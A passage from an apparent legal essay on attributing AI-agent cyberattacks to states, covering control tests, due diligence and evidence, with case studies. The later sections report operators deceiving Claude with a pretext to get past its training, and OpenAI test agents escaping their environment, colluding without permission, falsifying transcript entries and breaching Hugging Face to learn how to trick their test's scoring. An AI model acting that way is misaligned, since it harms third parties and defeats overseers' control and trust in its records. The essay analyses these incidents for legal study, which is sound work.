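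The overall control test would also fit many cyber proxies badly. The Yugoslavia tribunal designed it for armed groups with a command structure, which loose collectives of hackers rarely have. A contractor with three employees and a hundred AI agents is not an organised armed group either. Part of the tribunal's reasoning seems to apply, because the agents may follow the contractor more reliably than militiamen follow a commander. But that reasoning was about people under a leader's authority, and Article 8 still requires a person or group of persons. Lawyers who want a looser test for AI agents would need to write one for a principal and a small contractor instead of adopting overall control.

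### The hospital attack under Article 8

On the facts given in the hospital example, V cannot attribute the attack to S on any of the three grounds. V can show that S paid the contractor but not what S asked for, and no message from S mentions hospitals, so V cannot establish an instruction. Direction requires a continuing relationship, which a single payment for one job does not show. V would have a better case if S kept the contractor on a retainer and paid bonuses after attacks it liked, because the bonuses could be the kind of inducement Mačák describes.

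S did not have effective control, because nothing suggests that it decided how the operation would start, proceed or end. The overall control test would not help V, because S supplied money but took no part in planning, and the contractor is not an organised armed group. S could still become responsible under Article 11 by acknowledging the attack and adopting it as its own, but it has disowned the attack.

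Suppose S had sent the contractor a list of targets that included the hospital network. The attack would then be attributable to S because S instructed it, and V would not need to prove control. This is consistent with the Nicaragua case, where choosing targets was not enough for attribution. Nicaragua was complaining of killings and kidnappings that the contras committed during their operations, whereas V is complaining of the attack on the listed target itself.

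If the list contained only ministries, the attack on the hospital would go beyond S's instructions, and V would again have to prove control. If the list covered "all government networks" and the hospital was public, S would find it harder to argue that the attack exceeded its instructions. Any target list would also strengthen the case for overall control, since Mačák thinks a state that supplied hackers with malware and coordinated their targets would probably meet that test. V's main remaining obstacle would then be that the contractor has no armed group.

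If S has a kill switch but never uses it, the answer stays the same under both control tests. The answer changes if S uses the switch to run the operation, for example by making the agent pause at each new network until an officer lets it continue, because S would then be deciding where the agent went. The officer who approved the hospital network would also have performed an official act, so V might not need Article 8.

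Daily reports show what S knew, but knowing about an attack or tolerating it does not make the attack the state's own act. S's knowledge may matter more to whether it should have prevented the harm. If Tuesday's report states that the agent has entered the hospital network and is about to disable it, and S replies "carry on", the contractor is acting on S's instructions from that point. Anything the agent did on Monday remains the contractor's own act. Silence is more ambiguous, but if S and the contractor had agreed that the work would continue unless S objected, silence would come close to an instruction.

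S would probably have effective control if it chose the targets, read the reports, and also paused or redirected the agent while it was operating. An order to avoid hospitals would then not protect S if the agent attacked one anyway. If S had only given the contractor its instructions and left it to carry them out, the same order would probably defeat V's claim.

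## Responsibility for what a state failed to prevent

If V cannot show that S instructed or controlled the contractor, it may still have a claim against a state for that state's own conduct, such as knowingly letting the attack continue, helping another state carry it out, or embracing it afterwards. V may also have such a claim against state T, which had no part in planning the attack but has the agent's servers on its territory.

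A state that fails to prevent an attack commits a different wrong from the attacker's. It is responsible for its own inaction, so the victim doesn't have to prove who ordered the attack but may receive less compensation.

### The Corfu Channel minefield

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The explosions killed 45 officers and sailors and injured 42 others, by the ICJ's count.

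The ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* held Albania responsible for failing to warn approaching ships about a minefield, although the judges never found out who had laid it. Britain blamed two Yugoslav warships acting with Albania's agreement. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines being loaded onto them. The judges did not think this evidence proved so grave a charge, but they concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield. They relied partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory "to be used for acts ...". Lawyers now usually discuss this obligation as due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by others.

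Albania's control over its waters did not by itself shift the burden of proof or prove that Albania knew about the mines. But a state in that position cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and may have to explain what it did to find out. Because victims can rarely gather evidence on another state's territory, the judges let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt.

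Much of that evidence showed how closely Albania watched the channel. Its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946, and its look-outs had orders to report every movement there. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. To test what the look-outs could have noticed, naval experts sent out a blacked-out boat on a moonless night, and observers at one look-out post saw and heard it clearly. Albania's later behaviour also counted against it. It protested when Britain swept the mines, but it did not protest that someone had laid them in its waters, and it opened no inquiry.

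Albania's obligations depended on how much time it had. If the mines had been laid the night before the explosions, a general notice to shipping might have been impossible. But a look-out post reported the warships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn them. The judges held Albania responsible for the explosions and the resulting deaths and damage, and ordered further proceedings on Britain's claim for £875,000. Albania owed compensation for the damage the mines had done even though its wrong was failing to warn the ships.

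### Serbia's failure at Srebrenica

In 2007 the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, although it did not attribute the genocide itself to Serbia. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but it does not have to succeed. Bosnia therefore did not have to prove that Serbia could definitely have stopped the killing. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state, through close political, military and financial ties. It could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide once their forces had decided to occupy Srebrenica. Yet Serbia did nothing to prevent the killing, claiming that it was powerless to do so.

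Bosnia also accused Serbia of complicity, which required more knowledge than the duty to prevent genocide did. Awareness of a serious risk was enough to require Serbia to act, but for complicity the judges wanted proof that the Serbian authorities had supplied aid when they were clearly aware that genocide was about to happen or was under way. The claim failed because nobody showed conclusively that the authorities had learned of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica.

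Serbia paid no compensation because the judges could not say with enough certainty that it would have averted the genocide if it had tried. Bosnia received only a formal declaration that Serbia had broken its obligation. In the Corfu Channel, by contrast, a warning would very probably have kept the destroyers out of the minefield. A victim's compensation for a failure to prevent harm therefore depends heavily on whether prevention would have worked.

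V can't simply rely on the duty that Serbia breached. That duty comes from the Genocide Convention, and it applied to Serbia because Serbia had influence over the killers, who were outside its territory. The Corfu Channel obligation covers many more kinds of harm but is tied to a state's territory.

### Helping another state

Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it. The International Law Commission's commentary also requires that the helper intended to facilitate the wrong. Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge alone should be enough. Under either standard, the helper is responsible for its assistance and for the harm to which that assistance contributed, while the other state remains responsible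 for the act itself.

Suppose S's intelligence service ran the agent itself, and officials in T arranged the servers because they wanted the attack to succeed. T would be responsible under Article 16 for assisting S. T would not be responsible under that article if its officials thought S wanted the servers for an embassy website.

Article 16 doesn't cover help to private groups, so it doesn't apply to S's payment to the contractor, whatever S knew. Bosnia could accuse Serbia of complicity with forces that were not Serbia's own only because the Genocide Convention has a separate rule against complicity. If V can't attribute the contractor's attack to S, it can't use Article 16 against T either, because no state has committed a wrongful act that T could have assisted. V would then have to rely on T's duty of due diligence.

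### Adopting an act afterwards

Article 11 treats a private act as the state's own to the extent that the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. The leading example is the Tehran embassy case, which the ICJ decided in 1980. The Court held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and its staff from militants, since the authorities knew they had to act, had the means and did nothing. It did not treat the initial seizure itself as Iran's act. About two weeks after the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini declared that the militants would keep the embassy and the hostages until the United States handed over the former Shah. The Court held that from then on the occupation was an act of the Iranian state.

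Iran was therefore responsible first for its own inaction and then for holding the hostages. Once a state adopts an act as its own, it is responsible for the act itself, not only for failing to prevent it.

Chen and colleagues explain that adoption must be clear and explicit and come from the highest level of government. Approving of an attack or benefiting from it is not enough. Chatham House gives the example of President Putin's 2017 remarks about the "theoretical possibility" that patriotic hackers had interfered in American elections. Those remarks were unlikely to count as adoption, but an unequivocal endorsement of the hackers' acts as part of a Russian state effort might have.

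A state that values deniability can easily avoid saying such a thing. Article 11 matters more when a state wants to use an attack that it did not order. If S announced that V's hospitals would stay offline until V released a prisoner, S would be acting much as Iran did. Chen and colleagues also report a suggestion that a state may adopt an operation through conduct, by using its own cyber capabilities to protect it from attempts to stop it. If S's officers blocked V's efforts to shut down the agent, V could argue that S had adopted the operation even though S had announced nothing.

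### Whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven norms for behaviour in cyberspace. One was that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for wrongful acts carried out with information technology. The norms are voluntary, but this one closely follows the Corfu Channel judgment. States disagree about whether a binding duty also exists.

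Chatham House finds that most states that have published a position on international law in cyberspace consider due diligence binding there, as do the European Union and the African Union in their common positions. France and Switzerland have explicitly said that a victim may take countermeasures against a state that breaches the duty. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that due diligence is a rule of customary international law.

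Those who consider the duty binding can argue that the ICJ stated a general rule about territory in 1949, which applies to servers on a state's territory as it does to mines in its waters. Agreeing on a voluntary norm would not have cancelled that rule. Their opponents can reply that custom depends on what states do and accept as law, and that the experts wrote "should" in 2015 rather than describing a legal duty. The first argument seems stronger when a state knows about a particular attack and ignores it, because that is close to what Albania did. It is weaker for a duty to inspect networks in advance, which the 1949 judgment did not impose.

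Chatham House notes that even supporters have not settled whether a state must actually know about the harmful activity or whether it is enough that it should have known. It is also unclear whether a state must take precautions or need only take reasonable measures to end an attack that has begun.

The dispute affects what V may do about T. If due diligence is binding and T breaches it, V may take proportionate countermeasures. If it is only a norm, V is limited to unfriendly but lawful steps, such as protesting or expelling diplomats. If V takes countermeasures and is wrong about the law, it may be acting unlawfully. Some scholars would let V direct countermeasures at the hackers rather than at T, but this is also unsettled.

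### What the duty does about hacker proxies

In its study of Russia's cyber proxies, Chatham House suggests that holding states responsible for harbouring and inciting hackers may achieve more than trying to loosen the tests of control. A victim could then complain about a state's tolerance of a gang without proving that anyone gave the gang orders.

But Chatham House does not expect the duty to restrain Russia much. The Russian government has shown no sign of investigating the large amount of cybercrime that comes from its territory, and denies responsibility for it. The duty is more useful with governments that would cooperate if they could, because it encourages them to build the capacity to investigate. Chatham House would also like a public list of negligent states, modeled on the one that the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, keeps of countries with weak controls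 on financial crime. The list could put pressure on a state without a court case.

The victim has a stronger legal case in wartime, because the Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. Chatham House takes this to mean that states must not incite civilian hackers to attack hospitals. Russia and Ukraine must also inform hackers under their authority of the rules and act to suppress violations.

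### Servers, model providers and released models

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states that allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to states, whether someone misused the agent or it malfunctioned. A host state would therefore not need to decide whether the hospital attack was deliberate before trying to stop it.

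Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) write in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* that due diligence depends on "identifiable human intent", which may be missing when software chooses its own actions. But due diligence does not seem to depend on the attacker's intent, since the judges in the Corfu Channel case held Albania responsible for what it knew and failed to do, without knowing who had laid the mines.

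The difficulty is greater for their main subject, defensive AI that reacts within milliseconds. If such a system protects one country's power grid by blocking traffic that another country depends on, no government could learn of the harm in time to prevent it. Any duty to prevent it would have to apply earlier, when people design the system and set its limits. Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend fixed limits on what such systems may do and records that let others audit them.

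How much a state can do about an attacking agent depends on its connection to the agent:

- **Servers on its territory.** This is the closest match to the Corfu Channel. Once the state learns that an agent is attacking from a particular server, it can have the hosting company disconnect the machine and preserve the records. The agent may have copies elsewhere, but the state is not responsible for failing to stop those.
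- **A model provider under its jurisdiction.** The provider can close the account through which the agent reaches its model, even if the agent's other software runs abroad. It is less clear that the state's *territory* is being used, especially if the model itself runs in a foreign data centre. The case for a duty is then that the state has legal power over a company that can stop the harm.
- **Open-weight models released there.** Anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines. Neither the developer nor its government can withdraw the copies or switch off an agent that uses one. The government could act only before release, for example by requiring tests for dangerous hacking abilities, so V would have to rely on the disputed idea that due diligence includes precautions.

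Knowing that criminals might misuse an open-weight model is also much less specific than knowing about a minefield. It would be hard to hold a state responsible for every later attack with a model that has many lawful uses. The state where someone runs the model usually has more power to stop a given attack, so it is the more natural target of a claim.

The provider of a hosted model may see signs of an attack in its logs, but a private company's knowledge is not automatically the government's. If the duty to prevent an attack applies only when a government actually knows about it, a government that never asks its AI companies to report serious misuse can avoid that duty. A rule that also covered what a government should have known would make the duty harder to avoid.

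This is also politically awkward because American companies make the models that run most of the widely used agents, and the United States rejects a binding duty. A victim may get quick help from an American provider but would struggle to persuade the US government that international law required that help.

### Whether anyone can watch millions of agents

A government might object that it cannot watch millions of AI agents, most of which are booking flights or writing code. An attacking agent may look much like one running a legitimate security test, and inspecting everyone's traffic would seriously invade privacy.

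This is a good argument against a duty to monitor every agent, but due diligence doesn't require that. Chatham House describes it as an obligation of conduct whose content depends on the state's capacity and the facts. Reasonable measures might include making harmful hacking a crime, setting up an emergency response team, and keeping a contact point that other countries can reach quickly, none of which involves watching individual agents. Once V has sent T the address of a server that is attacking a hospital, the number of other agents in T is a weak excuse for not acting.

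The objection regains some force if states also receive millions of warnings. Victims may use AI to detect attacks and send complaints automatically, and some complaints will be mistaken or malicious. A state could reasonably check a complaint before disconnecting a business, and handle complaints from hospitals before those from online shops, but it would be less reasonable to leave every complaint unread because there were too many.

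Agents' speed creates a harder problem. Albania had almost two hours to warn the destroyers, but an agent might disable a network before anyone in T has opened V's message. T would then have met its duty without preventing any harm, and V would have no claim against it. The duty to take reasonable steps is fair to host states, but it leaves victims with the losses from fast attacks unless they can hold someone else responsible.

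The Corfu Channel case also suggests that monitoring carries a legal risk. Albania's close watch over its coast helped to prove that it knew about the mines. A government that scans its networks carefully will learn of more attacks than one that doesn't, and so will have to act on more of them. If the law also counted what a state should have known, states would gain less by not looking, but those with few resources would worry about being held responsible for attacks they couldn't realistically detect.

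### The hospital attack: states T and S

T has not breached a duty merely because the agent used servers on its territory. But suppose V's investigators notify T at 9:00 a.m. and provide the server's address and evidence of the attack. If T's response team promptly contacts the hosting company and the company disconnects the server, T has done what it should, even if the agent disabled the hospital network at 9:30.

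If the duty is binding and T ignores the message for three days while the agent spreads to more hospitals, V has a strong case that T breached it. T would be responsible for that failure, not for the attack by S or the contractor. V could seek compensation for the damage that a prompt disconnection would have prevented, but not for the hospital that was already offline at nine. V may find causation easier to prove than Bosnia did, because technical records can show what the agent did after T received the warning and whether it depended on that server.

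T's delay does not by itself entitle V to break into the server. After the explosions in 1946, the Royal Navy swept the Corfu Channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure evidence, and the ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. V might plead necessity, which, as Chatham House notes, does not require V to attribute the attack to a state. But V would have to show that breaking in was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, and that it did not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Breaking in to stop an attack that was still shutting down intensive care units might qualify, but breaking in a month later to search for evidence would not.

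Unlike T, S paid the contractor and can probably stop the attack with one message. Suppose the contractor reports on Tuesday that the agent is disabling hospitals, and S does nothing. S's inaction doesn't make the attack its own act. But if the contractor is working from S's territory, S is knowingly allowing its territory to be used to attack V, and V can claim for any harm from Tuesday onwards that S could have stopped.

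If the contractor works from another country, the territorial duty may not apply to S. S still has influence over the contractor, at least through money, but V would need a rule under which influence is enough to create a duty. The Genocide Convention contains such a rule for genocide, and in wartime V could invoke S's duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. In peacetime, V may have only the smaller claim about S's payment.

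S might also have arranged never to receive a report. If the law requires actual knowledge, that arrangement could defeat V's claim. If the law requires only that S should have known, V could point out that S hired someone to act against V and asked nothing about methods or targets. V would still need evidence that S had some reason to expect an attack like this one.

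## Finding out who was behind an agent

Some of the claims V could bring need much more evidence than others. To complain that state T ignored a warning, V has to trace the attack to a server in T and show that T knew about it. To hold S responsible for the attack itself, V has to trace it from its hospitals to S's intelligence service, and S and the contractor hold most of the evidence for the last steps.

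### The links V must prove

| Link | Evidence that can prove it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the damage to a machine or account | Network records, files the attacker left behind, the model provider's logs | The machine may belong to another victim |
| From the account to the operator | Payment details, identity checks, login addresses | The operator may have used a stolen identity or someone else's account |
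| From the operator to the principal | Bank transfers, contracts, intercepted messages, witnesses | The principal may have paid for something else |
| From the principal to the act | Instructions, target lists, approvals, reports | The principal may have spoken its instructions aloud or kept them vague |

Doubts about the links accumulate. If V is 90 percent sure of each of the four links, assuming the earlier ones hold, it is only about 66 percent sure of the whole chain (0.9⁴). Judges don't calculate like this, but the arithmetic shows how a case can look strong at every step and still be weak overall.

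Sometimes a single piece of evidence proves several links. If the contractor testified that an officer of S had asked for an attack on the hospitals, V could show both who the principal was and what the instruction was. Computer forensics rarely proves both, so witnesses still matter in a case about software.

V doesn't always need all four links. If S's own intelligence service ran the agent, identifying the operator also identifies the state, and V doesn't have to find an instruction.

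### How much proof a court wants

The Articles on State Responsibility leave out questions of evidence. Chen and colleagues explain that a state which alleges a fact before an international court normally has to prove it. Some writers would reverse this burden for cyber attacks. They argue that the state whose infrastructure was used has better access to the evidence, so it should have to prove that it was not responsible. Chen and colleagues find no basis for this reversal in present law. They also cite a 2015 report in which United Nations experts wrote that signs that an attack came from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. A reversed burden would also help anyone who wanted to frame another country. S's contractor rented servers in T, so under a reversed burden T would have to prove that it had nothing to do with the attack.

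Lawyers commonly distinguish four standards of proof. Prima facie evidence establishes a fact unless the other side rebuts it. A preponderance of evidence outweighs the evidence on the other side. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the usual standard in criminal trials, leaves no rational doubt.

No single standard of proof applies in all international disputes. In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, a standard that Chen and colleagues consider close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. If V accuses S of deliberately shutting down hospitals, the judges may require similar evidence. V might therefore do better to bring a less serious charge that it can prove, even if it believes the more serious one.

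V may use indirect evidence, as Britain did in the Corfu Channel case, if the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. Chen and colleagues note that digital forensics often supports only inferences, but that these may together lead to a conclusion. Suppose S paid the contractor two days before the attack, the agent's operator logged in during S's office hours, and a state news agency in S reported the outage before the hospitals did. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but the three together are harder to explain away. V would still have to address the possibility that the contractor was working for another customer.

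V's best evidence may be on the servers in T, and its investigators may be tempted to break in and copy it. The ICJ has no explicit rule against using evidence that a state obtained unlawfully. It condemned Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters but still relied on what the Royal Navy had found there. V might therefore use the copied files to win its case against S and still owe T reparation for the intrusion.

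### Accusations outside court

No international court has yet decided a dispute about a cyber attack, so governments mostly judge the evidence themselves. Chen and colleagues describe a prevailing view that more severe responses should require stronger proof. On this view, V could expel a diplomat on weaker evidence than it would need for countermeasures.

The Chinese and European members of the group disagree about whether this is a legal requirement. The European lawyers think that international law sets no standard of proof outside court, and that a state which retaliates against the wrong country bears the consequences of its mistake. The Chinese lawyers think that a state must reach some threshold of proof before it acts, though they accept that the threshold may be impossible to define. Governments' statements don't settle the matter. Germany wants "a sufficient level of confidence"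 and Estonia a reasonable level of certainty, while Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard.

The two groups also disagree about whether a government may base a public accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence. The Chinese lawyers would prohibit this, while the European lawyers would allow it if the accusation is correct but still hold the government responsible for how it got the evidence.

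A government that makes a public accusation may keep its evidence secret, leaving other governments to decide whether to trust the accuser. No state that has published a position on international law in cyberspace says the law requires disclosure, though Russia has said states should not publicly blame others without supplying technical evidence.

### One proposal: three levels of attribution

Malik and colleagues divide attribution into three levels, each with its own test:

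- **Technical attribution** identifies whose system carried out the operation. It requires several independent forensic clues that point to the same state, none of which would be enough alone.
- **Operational attribution** identifies who deployed the system. It requires a documented authorisation that names the unit or commander who configured and activated it.
- **Command attribution** concerns the commander who authorised the deployment. That person must have known, or should have known, what category of acts the system would carry out, and must have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent its unlawful use.

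They apply the levels to Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that US authorities attributed to China. The Volt Typhoon attackers avoided distinctive tools and methods, which left investigators with few clues to compare.

| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Strong | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| NotPetya | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
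| Volt Typhoon | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

The technical attribution of NotPetya rests on a 2020 US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers. Prosecutors cited a known password-stealing tool, destructive code that resembled the same group's earlier work, and infrastructure that overlapped with a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. The password tool proves little alone, since anyone can download it, but the three together are more persuasive.

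The verdicts show that a forensic investigation can succeed without establishing who gave the order. But the operational test requires more than the law does. If the six officers released NotPetya as part of their work, it was Russia's act under Article 4, even if no one ever finds a written authorisation. The absence of such a document from the public record therefore does not necessarily weaken the legal case. Malik and colleagues call legal attribution eventually resolvable in two of the three cases, which is hard to reconcile with a table in which no operation passes the second or third test.

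They also say they are not trying to improve the standards of evidence. Their levels are for systems that a state's own forces deploy, so they only partly fit the hospital example. A provider's log might show that the contractor launched the agent, but none of the levels tests whether the contractor was working for S.

### How AI agents change the evidence

Investigators often recognise a group of hackers by its habits, such as the code it reuses, the servers it prefers or the hours it works. AI agents can make these habits harder to see. Two unrelated attackers who use the same model may produce similar code, and an agent can work at any hour.

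*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attackers who relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers commonly use. The software they built themselves mainly connected those tools to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A victim that found the tools on its network would learn little about who had sent them.

Large numbers of agents can also hide the people behind them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, report that only 17,000 people were behind those accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. They argue that authorship and accountability become much harder to trace when a few people act through so many agents. An investigator who saw ninety accounts spreading the same false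 story could easily conclude that many people were involved when one person ran them all.

But once investigators identify that person, they may be able to explain all ninety accounts. A platform that records who registered each agent can quickly link the accounts to that person. Moltbook evidently held some identifying information, because a badly configured database exposed tens of thousands of email addresses. The number of agents is therefore a bigger obstacle to outsiders than to the company that runs the platform.

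Agents that run on commercial models also leave evidence that human hackers usually don't. At the campaign's peak, Anthropic saw thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human team could have typed. It says the sustained activity was eventually detected. Claude also wrote detailed notes on stolen passwords, the systems it had found and the progress of each attack, which allowed one operator to take over from another. This left a record on a foreign company's servers, which a spy agency would normally want to avoid.

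A provider's log is good evidence of what a customer typed and what the model produced, but weaker evidence of who the customer was, since people can lie when they open an account. Providers also choose how long to keep logs and whom to show them to, unless the law requires otherwise.

Experts disagree about how much difference AI makes. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a workshop of lawyers and technical specialists, who expected AI to make attacks harder for victim states to detect, partly because malicious code can rewrite itself. Some participants thought this was only a difference of degree, while others worried that the scale and speed of attacks would soon exceed what states could handle. Attribution may depend more on whether attackers use a commercial model or run their own.

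### The campaign Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

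Anthropic could see from the logs, in unusual detail, how the operators worked. The operators chose the targets, and Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators returned at important points to approve an attack, the use of stolen passwords or the final selection of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

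These approvals are valuable evidence because an operator who reads a report on a target's weaknesses and then approves an attack can't plausibly say that the agent acted on its own. The operators had also told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. That lie helped them get past the model's training, but a log of it suggests that they knew they had no permission.

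Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The public evidence for this is thin. Anthropic's report describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and says it seems to have passed its access to other teams, but a large criminal organisation might also fit that description. CyberScoop described the group as previously unknown, so other investigators had no established record of its habits to compare with the new attacks.

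The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times report, points out that Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in its attribution without disclosing how it had identified the hackers. Anthropic didn't name the targets either. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that reports on intrusions usually include "indicators of compromise", such as the tools an attacker used or the addresses of its computers, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic's report includes none of these indicators.

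Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding details. Explaining how it recognised the group could help the attackers hide next time, and victims may not want publicity. But without those details, outsiders cannot check the connection to China. The day after the announcement, Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking.

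China could therefore still plausibly deny involvement to the public, whatever Anthropic told the authorities in private. Anthropic's attribution may well be right, since it could see account records and activity that nobody else could. But the published evidence, though strong on what the accounts did, is weak on who was behind them.

A court also couldn't decide whether a state was responsible from the phrase "state-sponsored" alone. The phrase could describe an army unit, a contractor on a government's payroll or a gang that a government tolerates, and the law treats these very differently. The approvals in Anthropic's logs show that the operators controlled the campaign, but they don't establish that those operators were under China's control.

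### The breach at Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face case, the operator eventually identified itself. Agents running on OpenAI models were being tested for their hacking abilities when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. By the time Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it had recovered a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct what had happened and separate real damage from decoy activity.

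Hugging Face had a very detailed record of the attack but still could not tell which model had carried it out. It suggested that the attacker might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither was right. The attack came mainly from an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing, with a smaller contribution from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

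When Hugging Face first submitted the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

OpenAI's technical report shows that OpenAI did not recognise its own agents at first either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI machine and the same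 storage account in its own investigation.

Together, these matches connected the two investigations. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. The decisive clues were ordinary technical evidence, not the style of the attack or the model's way of writing, and they became conclusive when the two companies compared their records.

Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI without help, since it already had the machine's name. But a name in a log can be false or belong to another victim whose computer the attacker is using. OpenAI could confirm the connection because it had the agents' records. An operator that valued deniability would have deleted the files and said nothing. The speed of this attribution is therefore a poor guide to how long V would take to trace an agent whose operator wanted to stay hidden.

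### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI published its report on 26 August 2026. On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research published a separate analysis of the agents' behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had exchanged these without permission, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

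These are far better records than investigators usually have of a human conspiracy, but they are not completely reliable. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The examples METR found were small tests and easy to spot. It saw no sign that an agent had succeeded in rewriting its transcript afterwards, but could not rule that out, and most transcripts were missing some activity. A court therefore could not assume that an agent's log accurately records events.

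The investigators also needed AI to read the material, since many transcripts were extremely long. One AI assistant overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The assistants also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct look more innocent. Chen and colleagues warn that judges may need to examine AI-generated analysis closely because others must be able to follow and verify it. In a case with this much evidence, the opposing side would probably need AI as well, preferably a different model.

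METR took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI supplied the data, agreed the scope and could remove non-public information. METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to the conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later.

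The limits on subject matter are more important than the dates. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains in a summary under the same title that they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated the incident. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence about what the agents did, but must mostly rely on OpenAI for what its employees knew.

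### Evidence of an order, arranged ignorance or an accident

The available evidence strongly suggests that nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. METR found that the agents' instructions were to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program, and that under those instructions, they would fail if they used another method. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment. The reason they gave most often for the attack was to learn how the test's automated scoring worked so that they could trick it.

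The agent's reasoning can help show that it departed from its instructions, but it isn't reliable evidence of what the operator wanted. A model's explanation may not match what caused its behaviour, and it wouldn't mention a conversation between two managers that the model had no access to. If OpenAI's staff had privately hoped for such an attack, the transcripts would not necessarily show it. But nothing in either report suggests that they did, and OpenAI had little obvious reason to want one.

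It is harder to say how much warning OpenAI had. Its technical report describes agents sending one another unauthorised messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights an alert on 27 June. Employees traced it to agents in the same kind of test but decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they discovered agents had taken over an internal system. They disconnected it, made changes, and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the breach began.

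OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize at the time how important the agents' communication was. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. This looks more like a failure to understand warnings than a decision not to receive them. OpenAI had monitoring tools, people investigated the alerts, and the records survived. A company that wanted to avoid knowing would more likely have switched off the monitoring.

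An accident can still be foreseeable. METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs in the test were impossible to break into by the permitted method, and it found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Whether OpenAI should have expected the agents to attack another company is a question of negligence, and a company can be negligent without wanting or ordering any harm.

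In the hospital example, V would look for the same kinds of evidence, but S would be much less helpful. An order might appear in a target list, a message or an approval like those in Anthropic's logs. A bonus paid after the attack would also be suggestive, especially if the contract had mentioned only documents from a ministry.

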